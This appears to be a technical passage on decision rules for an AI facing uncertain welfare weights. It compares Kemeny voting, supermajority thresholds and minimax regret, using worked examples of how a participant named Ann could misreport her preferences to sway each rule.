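An AI could regain decisiveness by holding a vote among the weight vectors. *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) treats each vector as a voter who supports whichever of two options has the higher total under that vector's weights. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method uses the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' preferences over pairs of options.

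When Ann's weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, this method makes the AI choose as an agent with equal fixed weights would. As Ann's weight rises, the better of two options can change only once, so the option that wins at the middle weight has a majority. The same is true of any set that is symmetric around equal weights, including a ball, because each weight vector has a mirror image across the centre, and an option that leads at the centre must win at one or both of them. With such a set, the AI rewards the same lies as the fixed-weight agent.

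An asymmetric set can give a different answer. In a five-component example from Athanassoglou, two options tie at equal weights, but when every component keeps part of its equal weight, only 47.8% of the vectors support one of them. An option with a tiny lead at equal weights could therefore lose the vote. The later *Multidimensional welfare rankings under weight imprecision* (Athanassoglou 2015) lets some vectors count for more than others. For Ann and Ben, the deciding weight is then the weighted median, so anyone who can influence how much each vector counts can shift it.

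Requiring a supermajority of weights to agree is a compromise between voting and unanimity. If 90% of the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 must agree, the rule works like unanimity among weights from 0.34 to 0.66. The undecided share falls from 24% to 20%. If X is the default, Ann has to exaggerate her loss by about 0.06 to block Y, compared with 0.015 under full unanimity.

### Minimax regret

Viappiani uses minimax regret to choose when the weights are uncertain. An option's regret at a given weight vector is the amount by which its total falls short of the best total at that vector. The AI picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

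$$\text{choose } x \text{ to minimise } \max_{w\in W}\Big[\max_y S_w(y)-S_w(x)\Big].$$

Like maximin, minimax regret can choose a compromise that no admissible weight vector ranks first. For the options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the largest regrets are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so the rule chooses the compromise. But it always compares options at the same weights, so a general complaint doesn't affect its choice.

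With two options and a symmetric set, minimax regret picks the same option as equal fixed weights. X's largest regret is Y's biggest lead over X, and vice versa. When some weights favor X and others favor Y, these leads occur at opposite ends of the range, and the option with the bigger lead is also ahead at the midpoint, where the weights are equal. Ann therefore gets X with the same lies that work on the fixed-weight agent.

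A third option creates a new kind of lie. Take the variant in which Y is worth (0.4, 0.6), and add an option Z worth 0.1 to Ann and 0 to Ben. Ann reports X and Y honestly but claims that Z is worth 0.98 to her:

| Option | Largest regret, honest reports | Largest regret, Z overstated |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Y | 0.020 | 0.226 |
| Z | 0.510 | 0.246 |

The AI switches from Y to X. Z now has the highest total when Ann's weight is 0.7, so Y seems to fall far short of it at that weight. X falls short by slightly less because Ann likes it better than Y. The same lie fails against an agent with equal fixed weights, which still picks Y (0.50, against 0.49 for Z), and against a maximin agent.

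Viappiani shows that the winner under minimax regret can depend on how voters rank other options, but not on how they rank options that another option beats at every weight. Ann's lie works because it leaves no single option that beats Z at every weight. Checking her reports for X and Y wouldn't expose the lie, but it is risky. If Ben valued Y at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the AI would pick Z, and Ann would get 0.1 instead of the 0.4 she would get by being honest.
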